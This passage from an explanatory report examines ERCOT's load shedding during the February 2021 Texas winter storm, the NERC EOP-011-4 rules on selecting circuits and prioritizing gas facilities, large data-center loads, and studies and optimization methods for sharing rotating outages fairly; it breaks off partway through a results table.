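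The nine minutes were also less safe than they sound, because low or rapidly changing frequency caused thirteen generator outages, totaling 3,959 megawatts, during the decline and recovery. One was a 933-megawatt coal unit that stayed online through the lowest frequency but tripped during the recovery. As frequency rose quickly, the unit's controls closed its turbine valves faster than the boiler could cool down, and the resulting pressure shut it off. An operator who cuts a very large amount of load as a precaution can therefore lose a power plant by making frequency rise too quickly.

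FERC and NERC write that the loss of those plants could "potentially" have caused a complete blackout, but they did not simulate what the relays would have done if frequency had dipped slightly lower. The relays might have stopped the fall, or the sudden loss of load might have pushed voltage and frequency high enough to trip more plants. But losing 17,000 megawatts with no reserve to replace them would probably have been more than the remaining stages could handle cleanly, and operators could not reasonably have waited to find out.

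It is harder to judge whether the operators should have ordered larger cuts sooner. The 1,000 megawatts ordered at 1:45 proved too little, but they could not have known that another 1,700 megawatts of generation would be lost within five minutes. Their reserve reading was not much help. It showed 1,435 megawatts at 1:50, when frequency was already below 59.5 hertz and any generator able to respond should have been responding. ERCOT later found that some companies that schedule plants had not updated their reserve figures promptly. Software that used that reading to decide how much load to cut would have had the same problem.

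### How ERCOT divided the order

ERCOT's operators decide a total. A table of fixed percentages, based on load, then divides it among the transmission operators. Magness listed the shares in force that week, from which the megawatts below follow:

| Transmission operator | Share | Of the first 1,000 MW | Of 20,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncor | 36.01% | 360 MW | 7,202 MW |
| CenterPoint (Houston) | 24.83% | 248 MW | 4,966 MW |
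| AEP Texas Central | 8.70% | 87 MW | 1,740 MW |
| CPS Energy (San Antonio) | 6.79% | 68 MW | 1,358 MW |
| LCRA | 5.96% | 60 MW | 1,192 MW |
| Austin Energy | 3.71% | 37 MW | 742 MW |
| Lamar County Electric Cooperative | 0.07% | 0.7 MW | 14 MW |

Ten smaller or mid-sized operators, not shown, accounted for the rest. Dividing load shed by preset percentages is common. MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 2)*, an article from the body that oversees reliability in much of the Midwest, describes the practice there. It adds that many operators have software that shows the load on each circuit in the plan and can rotate outages among the circuits at a set interval.

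Fixed shares save time. At 1:50 a.m., nobody had to discuss how much Houston and Dallas should each cut. But the shares don't account for how many circuits each utility can switch off. A city with hospitals and water plants on a large part of its network must cut the same percentage as a city without that constraint.

As usual, the transmission and distribution companies chose the circuits, mostly from prepared lists. Some could open breakers from the control room, but others had to send crews for part of their share of the cut. Companies usually cut a little more than their share to be sure of meeting it. By 2:15 a.m. ERCOT's load had fallen by 10,745 megawatts, compared with the 10,500 ordered.

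### Why the outages stopped rotating

Plants continued to fail on Monday, and by 7 p.m. ERCOT had raised the total load shed to 20,000 megawatts. By Magness's count, generation outages peaked at 52,277 megawatts, or 48.6 percent of installed capacity.

The utilities had planned to rotate the outages, as they had done successfully in February 2011, when ERCOT requested cuts of at most 4,000 megawatts for seven and a half hours. Magness said the 2021 cut was so large that some customers had to stay off for days to keep power on for essential services (S&P Global, 2021).

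Take a hypothetical utility with 1,000 megawatts of demand. ERCOT's rules require it to keep 25 percent, or 250 megawatts, on UFLS relays. Suppose circuits with hospitals, police stations, water plants and other critical customers carry another 350. That leaves 400 megawatts to rotate. If every circuit takes an equal turn, the share of time that each spends switched off is

megawatts ordered ÷ megawatts available to rotate

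The 2011 order was about 7 percent of what demand would otherwise have been. To meet it, this utility would cut 68 of the 400 megawatts it has available for rotation, so each circuit would be off for about four hours a day. The 2021 order peaked at about 26 percent. The utility would then have to cut 260 of the 400 megawatts, and each circuit would be off for nearly 16 hours a day. If it had only 260 megawatts available, it could not rotate the outages because every available circuit would have to stay off.

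In Austin, the utility's general manager said there was "no more energy we can shut off at this time" to bring other customers back, because every remaining circuit served critical loads. People in dark houses could see lights on in the next street, and people have asked since then who bore the outages, by income and race. Denton cut power even to critical loads, including nursing homes and water pumping stations, after the city lost its gas supply.

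The UFLS circuits became a bigger obstacle as the cuts grew. In the example, the utility's 250 megawatts of relay-protected load are a quarter of its original demand but 34 percent of the 740 megawatts left after the cut. One transmission operator told FERC and NERC that its UFLS circuits at times carried more than 60 percent of its load, which kept it from rotating much of the rest. If a utility can measure in real time how far its UFLS load exceeds the required 25 percent, it can add some of those circuits to the rotation and still meet the requirement.

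Several times, ERCOT's operators told utilities to cut load on the second stage of their UFLS circuits, which would otherwise trip at 58.9 hertz. FERC and NERC accept that the utilities had to use UFLS circuits but would have preferred them to start with the third stage, set at 58.5 hertz, because the grid is least likely to need it. Using either stage weakens this automatic protection, because a circuit that is already off cannot help stop the next fall in frequency.

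Cold load pickup also made it harder to rotate outages. After a long outage, heaters and refrigerators that would normally run at different times all start at once. If a circuit that used 10 megawatts before the outage comes back at 15, the operator has to switch off 15 megawatts elsewhere to reconnect it. Texas RE's *Update on Winter 2021 Event* (2021), a presentation by the region's reliability monitor, lists cold load pickup and ice damage as difficulties in restoring customers even after the load shed orders had ended.

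### Cutting power to the gas supply

Some of the circuits that utilities switched off supplied gas wells and processing plants. Most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the lists of critical loads. Facilities had to apply for that status, and an official form excluded "field services", a term that usually includes producers. The utilities chose which circuits to switch off, so ERCOT did not foresee the problem.

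At least one producer had signed up some of its sites for ERCOT's demand response program, offering to let ERCOT disconnect equipment that helped fuel power plants.

Load shedding that cut power to gas facilities could have reduced the gas supply to power plants and forced more load shedding. This happened to some extent, but the evidence suggests that it was not the main cause of the shortage. Freezing and bad roads accounted for most of the fall in gas production across the affected region. Loss of electricity accounted for a little over a fifth, including losses from lines that ice and wind had brought down. That share was already about 18 percent on the gas industry's day that began on the morning of February 14, most of which came before the first load shed order, and it was about 21 percent on February 17. Also, 60 percent of the gas-fired units with fuel problems had run into them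 by the end of February 14. Pipelines mostly had backup power at their major facilities.

The share of generation loss that came from fuel depends on how one counts. FERC and NERC attribute 31.4 percent of outages, reductions and failed starts to fuel, and 27.3 percent to gas supply in particular. Those are percentages of the number of incidents, over nearly two weeks, in Texas and the neighboring areas of SPP and MISO. Freezing equipment was behind 44.2 percent. Their snapshots for ERCOT alone, in megawatts, give fuel a smaller part:

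| ERCOT, unplanned outages | Freezing | Fuel | Mechanical or electrical | Other | Fuel's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of February 15 | 17,308 MW | 2,435 MW | 5,659 MW | 1,015 MW | 9% |
| Noon, February 15 | 29,680 MW | 4,194 MW | 7,432 MW | 3,617 MW | 9% |
| 5 p.m., February 16 | 26,918 MW | 6,746 MW | 8,038 MW | 1,598 MW | 16% |

Fuel-related outages grew by about 4,300 megawatts between the first and last rows. The gas figures make it unlikely that load shedding caused all of that growth, and even if it did, the growth would account for only about a fifth of the 20,000-megawatt cut. Still, 4,300 megawatts would have been enough to reconnect many homes. The outage categories also overlap. In written answers in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record (2021), ERCOT described fuel shortages, and even frequency-related outages, as directly linked to the cold.

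### What people decided that night and what earlier choices had settled

| Question | Who settled it | When |
|---|---|---|
| At what reserve level does each alert begin? | ERCOT's procedures | In advance |
| When does load shedding start, and how large is each order? | ERCOT's operators | In real time |
| How much does each utility cut? | The table of load shares | In advance |
| Which circuits go off? | Utilities' lists, then their operators as the lists ran out | Both |
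| Which customers have protection? | State rules, and customers who had applied | In advance |
| At what frequency do relays and plants trip? | ERCOT's rules and equipment settings | In advance |
| May utilities cut UFLS circuits by hand? | ERCOT's and the utilities' operators | In real time |
| How much load comes back, and when? | ERCOT's operators, who set the total | In real time |

ERCOT kept revisiting the last decision for three days. On Tuesday some plants returned and others failed, so it gained no generation overall. It eased the cuts during the day and increased them for the evening peak, keeping them between 15,000 and 19,500 megawatts, according to Texas RE. Milder weather on Wednesday allowed ERCOT to reduce the cuts, and late that night it told utilities to restore all remaining load, ending 70.5 hours of load shed. During the emergency, its control room handled more than 16,500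 calls with generators and transmission owners, compared with about 5,000 in a normal week.

ERCOT could in theory have reconnected some customers earlier by running down its reserves, as SPP did in July 2026. Over the three days, ERCOT let reserves fall below 1,430 megawatts for only about seven hours. But 1,430 megawatts is only about 7 percent of the 20,000 megawatts of load shed, so using all of that reserve would have shortened the outages slightly for a few customers and left everyone exposed to a repeat of Monday morning.

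### Were the operators right?

FERC and NERC conclude that the operators correctly used their emergency measures, including load shedding. The record of the night supports this, since the operators ordered larger cuts as generation losses grew, and frequency recovered with minutes to spare. ERCOT had cancelled its load shed drills for that winter because of the pandemic, but this does not seem to have slowed the first night's cuts. It may have mattered more later, when utilities had to improvise rotating outages on a scale none of them had planned for.

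The stronger criticism is about preparation in the years before the storm. After the 2011 storm, a federal inquiry recommended protecting plants against cold and reviewing which gas facilities counted as critical. Ten years later, 26 generating units in ERCOT had no winter plan. Even ERCOT's forecast for an extreme winter peak was 14.3 percent too low. A better choice at 1:45 a.m. could have made the worst ten minutes safer but could not have provided the generation that was missing on Tuesday.

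Local governments and utilities also drew criticism. A report on San Antonio's response, posted by CPS Energy, found that the city and its municipal utilities failed to respond adequately or give people timely information.

### What Texas changed

The state legislature passed Senate Bill 3, which took effect in June 2021. It requires power plants, and gas facilities that the state identifies as part of the electricity supply chain, to prepare for extreme weather. It also requires the state utility commission to examine whether companies followed their load shedding plans, and provides for at least one load shed drill each summer and winter. EOP-011 does not provide for such drills. In October 2021 the commission ordered generators to complete a first set of winter preparations by December 1.

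The same law required the utility commission and the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in Texas, to write rules for designating gas facilities as critical. Only facilities that are prepared to operate in a weather emergency can qualify. This condition also affects households, because each circuit that a utility protects for a gas facility leaves one fewer to rotate, and customers on the remaining circuits stay off longer. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024) later approved federal requirements on the same subject.

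## Choosing the circuits to switch off

An order to cut load specifies a number of megawatts, and sometimes a city. Someone then has to turn it into a list of breakers to open. Part 1.2.5 of NERC's *EOP-011-4* covers that list. It applies to manual load shedding and to the relays that disconnect load when frequency (UFLS) or voltage (UVLS) falls too low. A transmission operator's plan must have provisions to:

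- shed load by hand in a timeframe "adequate" for the emergency (1.2.5.1);
- minimize the overlap between the circuits it would shed, by hand or by relay, and those that serve designated critical loads (1.2.5.2);
- minimize the overlap between the manual circuits and the relay circuits (1.2.5.3);
- limit manual use of the relay circuits to situations "where warranted by system conditions" (1.2.5.4);
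- identify and prioritize critical natural gas loads (1.2.5.5).

None of the five comes with a number.

### From one sentence to five clauses

NERC's *EOP-011-1 Emergency Operations*, the first version, covered the choice of circuits in one sentence, which required manual load shedding to minimize overlap with automatic load shedding and be quick enough for the emergency. NERC did not mention critical customers.

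| Version | FERC approval | Change to the load shedding rules |
|---|---|---|
| EOP-011-1 | November 2015 | The original sentence |
| EOP-011-2 | August 2021 | None; it added cold-weather plans for power plants |
| EOP-011-3 | February 2023 | Critical loads; limits on cutting relay circuits by hand |
| EOP-011-4 | February 2024 | Critical loads on automatic relays; gas facilities; duties for distribution providers and transmission owners |

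FERC approved the second version six months after the Texas load shed, but NERC had written it in response to a cold spell in 2018. The third and fourth versions incorporated the lessons of 2021. FERC approved the fourth before the third had taken effect. The third version will never take effect in Ontario, according to *Ontario Enforcement Dates*, a chart from IESO, the province's grid operator.

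### How fast is "adequate"?

A single time limit would be hard to choose. When forecasters predict an evening shortage, a utility may have an hour to prepare. MISO held that Entergy had 30 minutes to relieve the overload near New Orleans in 2025. In Texas in 2021, a nine-minute timer was running on the power plants, and the cuts had to take effect well before it ran out.

Suppose a utility can open breakers carrying 200 megawatts from its control room but must send crews to switch off another 300. It can cut 500 megawatts if there is time for the crews to act, but only 200 if the cut must be immediate. A useful plan would state how many megawatts the utility can shed within five, ten and thirty minutes. Those figures could come from drills and past events. According to MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability*, operators in its region regularly drill manual load shedding.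 After a real order, they report how much they shed so that the coordinator or balancing authority can check the total.

### Overlap with the automatic relays

After the Texas load shed, FERC and NERC's joint inquiry recommended that utilities "separate" the circuits they switch off manually from those that relays switch off automatically and those serving critical load. NERC's drafting team kept the weaker word "minimize". NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for EOP-011-3* (2022) explains that complete separation is not always practical or warranted.

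Suppose a small utility has six circuits with equal loads. One serves a hospital, another serves a gas compressor station, and two have underfrequency relays. That leaves two for manual load shedding. If the utility's share of a load-shedding order is half its load, it must also switch off at least one of the other four.

NERC does not prescribe a method. A utility can keep separate lists of circuits, or use control room software that ranks them and blocks the operator from opening protected ones. With the software, an engineer has made the decision in advance, and the operator would have to override it to choose differently.

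The utility also decides how much overlap may remain. In its notes to the first version, NERC expected a utility to show that it had evaluated the overlap and to explain why the remaining overlap was "unavoidable or reasonable". The word "reasonable" is broad enough that one utility could have relays on 5 percent of its manual circuits and another on 20 percent, and both could have an acceptable explanation.

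NERC's 2022 rationale gives three examples of conditions that could justify cutting relay circuits by hand:

- The utility has run out of other circuits. The team calls using some relay circuits "the lesser evil" here and recommends starting with those set to trip at the lowest frequency.
- The utility has more load on relays than it needs, and can use the excess to give other customers a rest.
- The emergency is local. If one line into a city is about to overload, operators have to cut load in that city, whatever is on the circuits, and that can include critical load.

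The team wants plans to identify these conditions beforehand. That is fairly easy for the first two, which depend on quantities a utility can calculate. In a local emergency, nobody knows in advance which line will fail, so the operator will probably have to decide.

### Which loads are critical

The meaning of "critical" narrowed between the third and fourth versions of EOP-011. In 2022 the drafting team described critical loads as ones that may be essential to the electric system, public health or community welfare. The clause in the final text of EOP-011-4 covers designated critical loads "which are essential to the reliability of the BES".

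Read literally, the federal standard covers only loads that are essential to the reliability of the high-voltage grid. Utilities are therefore asked to keep a gas compressor off the list of circuits to switch off, but not a hospital or a nursing home. Utilities protect hospitals anyway because of state rules, local policy and common sense, but an auditor enforcing Part 1.2.5.2 would have little basis for objecting if a utility did not.

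In both rationales, the team writes that designated critical loads should not all have the same priority, and that operators may have to shed some of them to preserve the system if conditions keep deteriorating. The depth and duration of the cuts and the season all affect the ranking. A water plant with a full tank can probably go without power for an hour, but not for a day.

### Ranking the gas supply

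For gas, the joint inquiry wanted utilities to identify critical facilities and protect them from both manual and automatic shedding. In NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for EOP-011-4* (2023), the drafting team rejected a broad expectation of "protecting" them as unreasonable and chose "prioritization" instead. It suggests three tiers:

1. The facilities that matter most to power plants stay off every load shedding list.
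2. Others that are not on relays lose power by hand only if the size of the order makes it necessary.
3. Others that are on relays move to the steps that act at lower frequencies or after longer delays.

For example, the team would give compressors on pipelines that feed power plants higher priority for power than gas production sites. But in Texas in 2021, pipelines mostly had backup power at their major facilities, while loss of electricity reduced gas production. A utility that copied this ranking without checking for backup generators could cut power to a site that needs the grid while protecting one that can run without it.

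Utilities also have to find these facilities. They can send criteria to gas companies and ask which sites qualify, rely on lists that state rules already require, or use what they know from past emergencies. NERC declined to define "critical natural gas infrastructure load", arguing that a definition might be too broad and add little clarity. After utilities asked who decides which facilities qualify, it added the words "as defined by the Applicable Entity". NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2023), which replies to 62 sets of responses, explains that the Applicable Entity is the electric company, not the gas company.

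So the organization that knows less about gas makes the choice. The drafting team acknowledged this difficulty. It does not expect electric companies to become gas experts, and it warns that any part of the gas system may become critical during a storm. It proposes that the two industries address this by talking to each other before and during the event. FERC accepted this "flexible approach" and observed that it may require more coordination between the industries than in the past.

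A related provision, Part 2.2.8, stops balancing authorities from using critical gas facilities for demand response during periods of extreme cold. At least one Texas producer had signed up for demand response, and the inquiry had recommended prohibiting the use of critical gas facilities for it. Because NERC limited the exclusion to extreme cold, a gas facility can still earn money by offering to switch off in summer.

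### How many circuits are left

Suppose a utility's circuits carry 5,000 megawatts. Circuits with critical customers carry 1,500 of that, and UFLS circuits carry 1,250, or a quarter of the total. That leaves 2,250 megawatts on ordinary circuits that the utility can switch off in rotation.

If the utility has to shed 1,000 of the 2,250 megawatts on its ordinary circuits, 44 percent of those circuits are off at any time. With two-hour outages, a household would have power for two and a half hours between outages and would spend nearly 11 hours a day without it. If the utility had to shed all 2,250 megawatts, every ordinary circuit would be off and it could no longer rotate the outages.

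Each protected circuit lengthens the outages for everyone else. If the utility adds another 100 megawatts of gas facilities to its critical list, it has to keep 47 percent of the ordinary circuits off to meet the same 1,000-megawatt order, and each household on an ordinary circuit loses power for about half an hour more per day.

The calculation assumes that no circuit is both critical and on a relay. If 400 megawatts were both, the two protected groups would cover 2,350 megawatts, leaving 2,650 to rotate, and the 1,000-megawatt order would keep only 38 percent of that load off at a time. But from April 2027 the clause on critical loads requires the utility to minimize that overlap too. Moving the relays from those 400 megawatts to ordinary circuits would make critical customers less likely to lose power when frequency falls, but it would also make the rotating outages longer, because only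 2,250 megawatts would be left to rotate.

The second of NERC's examples works in the other direction. Suppose the utility only has to keep relays on a quarter of the load still connected. After a 1,000-megawatt cut, 4,000 megawatts remain and it needs 1,000 on relays, so it can have 250 megawatts of its relay circuits switched off at any time. In general, a quarter of any order can come from relay circuits:

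| Order | Ordinary circuits off at any time | If relay circuits supply a quarter of the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 44% | 33% |
| 1,500 MW | 67% | 50% |
| 2,250 MW | 100% | 75% |
| 3,000 MW | Not enough circuits | 100% |

This is a real gain, though in practice relays act in several stages and the utility would have to keep enough load on each stage. Operators who work from last summer's peak figures could easily switch off relay load that they still need.

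### Distribution companies get plans of their own

Many transmission operators cannot carry out these provisions themselves, because another company owns the circuits. Requirement R7 therefore makes each transmission operator annually identify and notify the distribution providers and transmission owners whose help it needs with load shedding. Some of these are "UFLS-only" providers, whose role in the standards is limited to the automatic relays. Under R8, each notified company must write, maintain and implement its own load shedding plan with the same five provisions.

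The company must also give its plan to the transmission operator "for review", but EOP-011-4 does not specify what happens next. Transmission operators must fix and resubmit their own plans when a reliability coordinator finds a risk in them, but NERC did not require the same of distribution companies. A transmission operator that thinks a distribution company has protected too many circuits can complain, but this standard gives it no power to make the company change its plan.

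FirstEnergy, a utility group, told NERC that it could not support R7 without knowing what its transmission operator, PJM, would expect of it. PJM operates the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. Texas RE wanted companies to acknowledge the notices they received. NERC declined to require this, calling it administrative, although the date of the notice matters.

A company has 30 months from its notice to comply. The April 2027 date that Coyne gives for R8 is 30 months after the standard took effect, so it applies to companies that were notified at that time. A company first notified in October 2025 would have until April 2028. Ontario's chart makes this explicit by giving the later of the two dates.

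The City and County of San Francisco thought the 30-month period was too long just to write a plan and suggested 6 to 12 months, with perhaps 18 more for companies that needed equipment. The Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the Pacific Northwest's transmission, thought the period was too short because the agency did not know how many critical gas loads the region had or how many relays it would have to relocate, design and install. NERC kept the 30 months to give companies time to budget for, buy and install equipment, but clarified that they could not use the period to postpone existing duties.

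San Francisco had the better argument about the planning, because asking a gas company which of its sites have backup power takes less time than moving a relay from one substation circuit to another. FERC seems to have had a similar concern, since it strongly encouraged companies to comply early if they could and to start talking to gas companies that same winter.

### What an auditor can check

The standard lists the evidence a transmission operator must have: a dated plan that the reliability coordinator has reviewed, a revision history, and records, such as operator logs or voice recordings, showing that it carried out the plan in any actual emergency. The operator must keep every version of the plan since its last audit.

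The violation levels follow the same pattern. Failing to maintain the plan is a moderate violation, failing to have it reviewed is high, and having no plan or not implementing it is severe. No level covers a poor definition of "adequate" or a badly chosen list of critical loads. NERC's two rationales contain plenty of advice on both, but neither document is enforceable.

An auditor can still ask how a utility made its choices, but would probably struggle to find a violation if the utility has documented them and followed them. This gives utilities an incentive to write vague plans. A utility that promises in its plan to shed 500 megawatts within ten minutes, and takes fourteen, has left a record of failing to implement its plan. One that promises only to act in an adequate time is harder to fault, but its plan is less useful to the operator on shift.

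### Data centers and other large loads

A neighborhood circuit may carry a few megawatts, while one large data center can use several hundred. Many of these centers connect directly to transmission lines, so they don't appear on a distribution company's list of neighborhood circuits, and the transmission owner may be the one who can disconnect them.

How utilities treat such customers has a large effect on everyone else. Suppose that 300 of the 2,250 ordinary megawatts in the example belong to one data center, and the order is again for 1,000:

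| Treatment of the data center | Other ordinary circuits off at any time | Hours off per day |
|---|---|---|
| Off first, for the whole emergency | 36% | 8.6 |
| Takes turns like everyone else | 44% | 10.7 |
| Never off | 51% | 12.3 |

EOP-011-4 permits all three. A data center seems unlikely to be "essential to the reliability of the BES" unless grid operators depend on it, so the standard doesn't require a utility to keep it on. The standard doesn't require the utility to cut it first, either. A data center with its own generators can keep working through an outage, which most homes can't.

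Texas has gone further by statute. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, covers customers of 75 megawatts or more that connect at transmission voltage after the end of that year. Before such a customer connects, its utility must have a procedure, and any equipment needed, for curtailing it when ERCOT orders firm load shed. The law exempts critical gas facilities and certain critical industrial customers. Operators will therefore be able to cut power to a large new data center, but someone still has to decide how soon and how deeply to cut it compared with the circuits around it.

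For a PJM stakeholder meeting on June 30, 2026, the consultancy E-Cubed Policy Associates supplied a copy of EOP-011-4 in which Paul Sotkiewicz had highlighted passages on the pages that contain R8. The copy includes no argument or proposal. But R8 is an obvious place to start for anyone who wants large loads in PJM to be switched off first, or wants to prevent that, because it covers the circuit owners' own load shedding plans.

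NERC's work on data centers has concentrated on other risks. ReliabilityFirst, another regional monitoring body, describes in its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026* (2026) a NERC alert with seven actions that companies must take on computational loads, in areas such as modeling, protection and control. In April 2026 NERC also proposed a new category of registered organization, the Computational Load Entity. According to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, it would have covered loads of at least 20 megawatts that connect at 60 kilovolts and include more than one megawatt of computing equipment. Registration would let NERC apply standards directly to data centers, but EOP-011-4 as now written does not apply to them, so utilities keep the duty to plan for cutting them off.

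## Sharing rotating outages fairly among customers

EOP-011-4 has no rule for dividing outages fairly among customers. A utility could cut power to one neighborhood every evening of a cold spell, leave it on in the neighborhood beside it, and still comply.

State rules mostly add to the list of protected customers. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah et al., 2023) notes that Texas law gives priority to areas with hospitals, police and fire stations, and water plants. The state's utility commission also lets a household register if a doctor certifies that someone there depends on electric medical equipment. Registration does not guarantee power, because one breaker often serves hundreds of homes and a utility that opens it cannot keep power on for just one of them. Neither rule covers how customers without special status should share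 the outage hours.

### Who lost power in Texas in 2021

In March 2021 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,500 adults in the ERCOT counties for the University of Houston. According to the university's *Winter Storm 2021 and the Lifting of COVID-19 Restrictions in Texas*, 69 percent had lost power, for an average of 42 hours. One of the researchers told the radio program Texas Standard that the average unbroken outage lasted 31 hours, so for many people the outages hardly rotated. In Harris County, which includes most of Houston, 91 percent lost power, compared with 64 percent in the other ERCOT counties (University of Houston, 2021). The university's *New Report Details Impact of Winter Storm Uri on Texans* reports that 78 percent of respondents did not believe the outages in their area were equitable.

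It is hard to check whether they were right, because researchers could not get detailed records of which areas lost power and have had to use substitutes.

Shah and colleagues divided Texas into squares about 450 meters wide and used satellite images to compare each square's brightness on the storm nights of February 15 to 18 with its normal nighttime brightness over the previous 13 months. After correcting for clouds and snow, they counted a square as dark if it had dimmed by at least 1.6 standard deviations. In Houston, they checked the results against voltage sensors. About 89 percent of the areas marked as dark did have outages, but the method missed roughly a quarter of the areas that had lost power. It also works poorly in sparsely populated places, and the satellite passes only once a night. An early version of the analysis, announced by UMass Amherst, found that areas with a high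 minority share were four times as likely to have lost power as mostly white ones. In the 2023 figures, the ratio was a little under two, which suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on the method.

A second satellite study, *Power Outage and Environmental Justice in Winter Storm Uri*, covered 4,182 census tracts but only one night, February 16, when the sky was clearest. Its outage map explained about 42 percent of the variation in the county outage rates that utilities reported.

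Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022), in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, looked for places in Harris County where mobile phone activity had dropped. In 106 of the county's 786 census tracts, it fell to almost nothing. Activity can drop because a phone's battery is flat, the nearest tower has failed or the owner has gone to stay with relatives. People who can charge a phone from a car or generator may hardly show up in such data even if their power is off. The team also had to leave out the night hours, when more than half the tracts had too little activity to measure.

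In *Social Disparities in the Duration of Power and Piped Water Outages*, Grineski, Collins and colleagues (2023) analyzed telephone interviews with 753 households in eight metropolitan areas. The interviews took place in July, five months after the storm, so some people may have misremembered how long their power was off. Only 81 of the households were Black.

| Study | What it measured | Race and ethnicity | Income |
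|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Share of people in dark areas at night | 33% in high-minority areas, 18–19% in mostly white ones | 22–24% at every income level |
| *Power Outage and Environmental Justice in Winter Storm Uri* | Share of each tract in the dark on one night | Weak link with Hispanic share (correlation 0.08), none with Black share | No link |
| Lee and colleagues | Tracts where phone activity almost stopped | Median Black share 20%, against 12% for the county; Hispanic share 44%, against 38% | Median $40,853, against $56,429 for the county |
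| Grineski and colleagues | Hours without power, adjusted for other factors | 58.6 for Black householders, 34.8 for white ones; no clear difference for Hispanic ones | No link |

### Why the studies disagree

All four studies found that at least one minority group fared worse. Their findings on income differ more, partly because they held different factors constant. In Shah and colleagues' raw figures, income made almost no difference. When they compared areas in the same county with the same minority share, the odds of an outage rose by about 8 percent for every additional $10,000 of median income. Poorer areas tend to have more minority residents, and areas with more minority residents lost power more often, which would offset the effect of income in the raw figures. The areas most likely to lose power were well-off ones with large minority populations.

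Lee and colleagues made no such adjustment, and they studied one county. Their measure may also partly reflect how well people could cope without power, which depends on money.

Geography affects the results on race too. Minority residents were concentrated in the south and east of Texas, where outages were more common. Within the same county, each additional percentage point of minority population raised the odds of an outage by about 1 percent, or roughly 60 percent over a 50-point difference. The studies' conflicting results for Black and Hispanic residents are harder to explain. A satellite image from one night and a household's memory of a whole week measure different things, and 81 households are a small sample.

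None of the studies can separate outages caused by load shedding from those caused by lines that ice had brought down, so they do not show that any utility chose to cut power to minority neighborhoods. Oncor, the largest distribution company in Texas, told E&E News that technical factors determined where it cut power, and denied that wealthy parts of Dallas had kept theirs (*Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*). But technical factors can also produce unequal outages.

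### The hospital's neighbors

A utility that spares a hospital from rotating outages usually spares every home on the same circuit. In E&E News' *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*, energy consultant Alison Silverstein described these neighbors as customers "who are essentially freeloading". She added that the areas without critical loads, which utilities cut first, tend to have more low-income residents.

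Having a critical facility does help protect an area from outages, but the effect seems too small to account for the gap in Texas between mostly white and high-minority areas. Shah and colleagues found that having at least one critical facility lowered an area's odds of an outage by 16 percent. For an area with a 33 percent chance of losing power, that would reduce the chance to about 29 percent. Even if every mostly white area had a critical facility and no high-minority area did, this would explain only about 4 of the 14 or 15 percentage points between them. The effect may be small partly because several circuits can serve the same area, and the hospital is on only one of them.

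When homes and shops are spared from rotating outages because they share a circuit with a critical customer, customers on ordinary circuits lose power for longer. The utility in the previous section has 1,500 megawatts on critical circuits and 2,250 on ordinary ones. Suppose that only 500 megawatts on the critical circuits serve critical customers and the rest serve homes and shops nearby. If the utility installed switches that could disconnect those neighbors separately, it would have 3,250 megawatts to rotate. Under a 1,000-megawatt order, each household in the rotation would be without power for 7.4 hours a day instead of 10.7. That would probably improve fairness more than any change to the rotation schedule, but the utility would have to pay for the switches.

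### Four ways to be fair

The usual aim in optimization is to cut as little load as possible in total, or to do it at the lowest cost. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026), a review of the field, calls this approach utilitarian and notes that it treats some customers worse because of where they are on the network. The main alternatives for load shedding are these:

- Equal hours: every customer in the rotation is off for the same length of time.
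- Equal share of demand: every district gives up the same percentage of the power it would have used.
- Worst-off first: the utility makes the longest outage as short as it can, then the second longest, and so on. Mathematicians call this "leximin", and *Fairly Wired* (2025) applies it to dividing scarce electricity.
- Weighting by vulnerability: an hour without power counts for more where people are old, ill or dependent on electric heat.

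All four sound reasonable, but they lead to different schedules. Suppose a utility has three districts that each use 100 megawatts, and it must cut 55 megawatts for 24 hours. Center has a large hospital, so 60 of its megawatts are on protected circuits and only 40 can be rotated. East has 80 megawatts that can be rotated and many elderly residents. South has no protected circuits, and its customers lost power for 12 hours yesterday.

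| Measure | Center | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Equal share of each district's demand | 11 hours | 5.5 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Worst-off first, counting yesterday | 11 hours | 11 hours | None |
| An hour in East counts double | 7.3 hours | 3.7 hours | 7.3 hours |

These are the hours for customers in the rotation. Every row cuts the same amount of energy, 1,320 megawatt-hours.

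Equal hours seems fair only if protected customers are left out of the count. When they are included, Center loses an average of 2.4 hours across its whole load and South loses 6. Equal shares, which work like the fixed percentages ERCOT uses to divide an order among utilities, correct this difference. But the extra hours fall on people in Center who don't live on the hospital's circuit, and they have as much reason to complain as anyone in South.

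The third row depends on how far back the utility counts outages. If it ignored yesterday's, worst-off first would give everyone 6 hours of outages. The last row depends on the weight of two and how the utility uses it. In the table, the weighted hours are equal. A utility that instead minimized the weighted total would leave East on all day and could meet the order by cutting power to Center and South for 9.4 hours each.

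### Writing fairness into the mathematics

Two papers turn fairness into a constraint that an optimization program must satisfy. In *Fairly Extreme* (Sundar, Deka and Bent, 2023), the program chooses how many megawatts to cut at each of n loads, d₁ to dₙ. It minimizes the total, within the limits of the generators and lines, subject to

(1 − ε + ε√n) × √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

The square root on the left grows when the cuts are concentrated. Suppose a program must cut 40 megawatts across four loads. The root is 40, the same as the total, if one load takes the whole cut, and 20, half the total, if each load takes 10. The operator sets ε between 0, which allows any division, and 1, which requires equal cuts in megawatts. Cutting 20 megawatts at each of two loads and nothing at the others satisfies the constraint for ε up to about 0.41.

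The three researchers tested this on a standard model network with 14 substations and 10 loads. They generated 9,765 scenarios, each with five damaged lines, and measured the extra load that a fair solution cuts as a percentage of the smallest possible cut. The second column below converts ε into the number of loads, out of ten, that would have to share the cut equally to just meet that level of fairness.

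| ε | Equivalent number of loads sharing the cut | Scenarios with no solution | Highest price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 0 | 74% |
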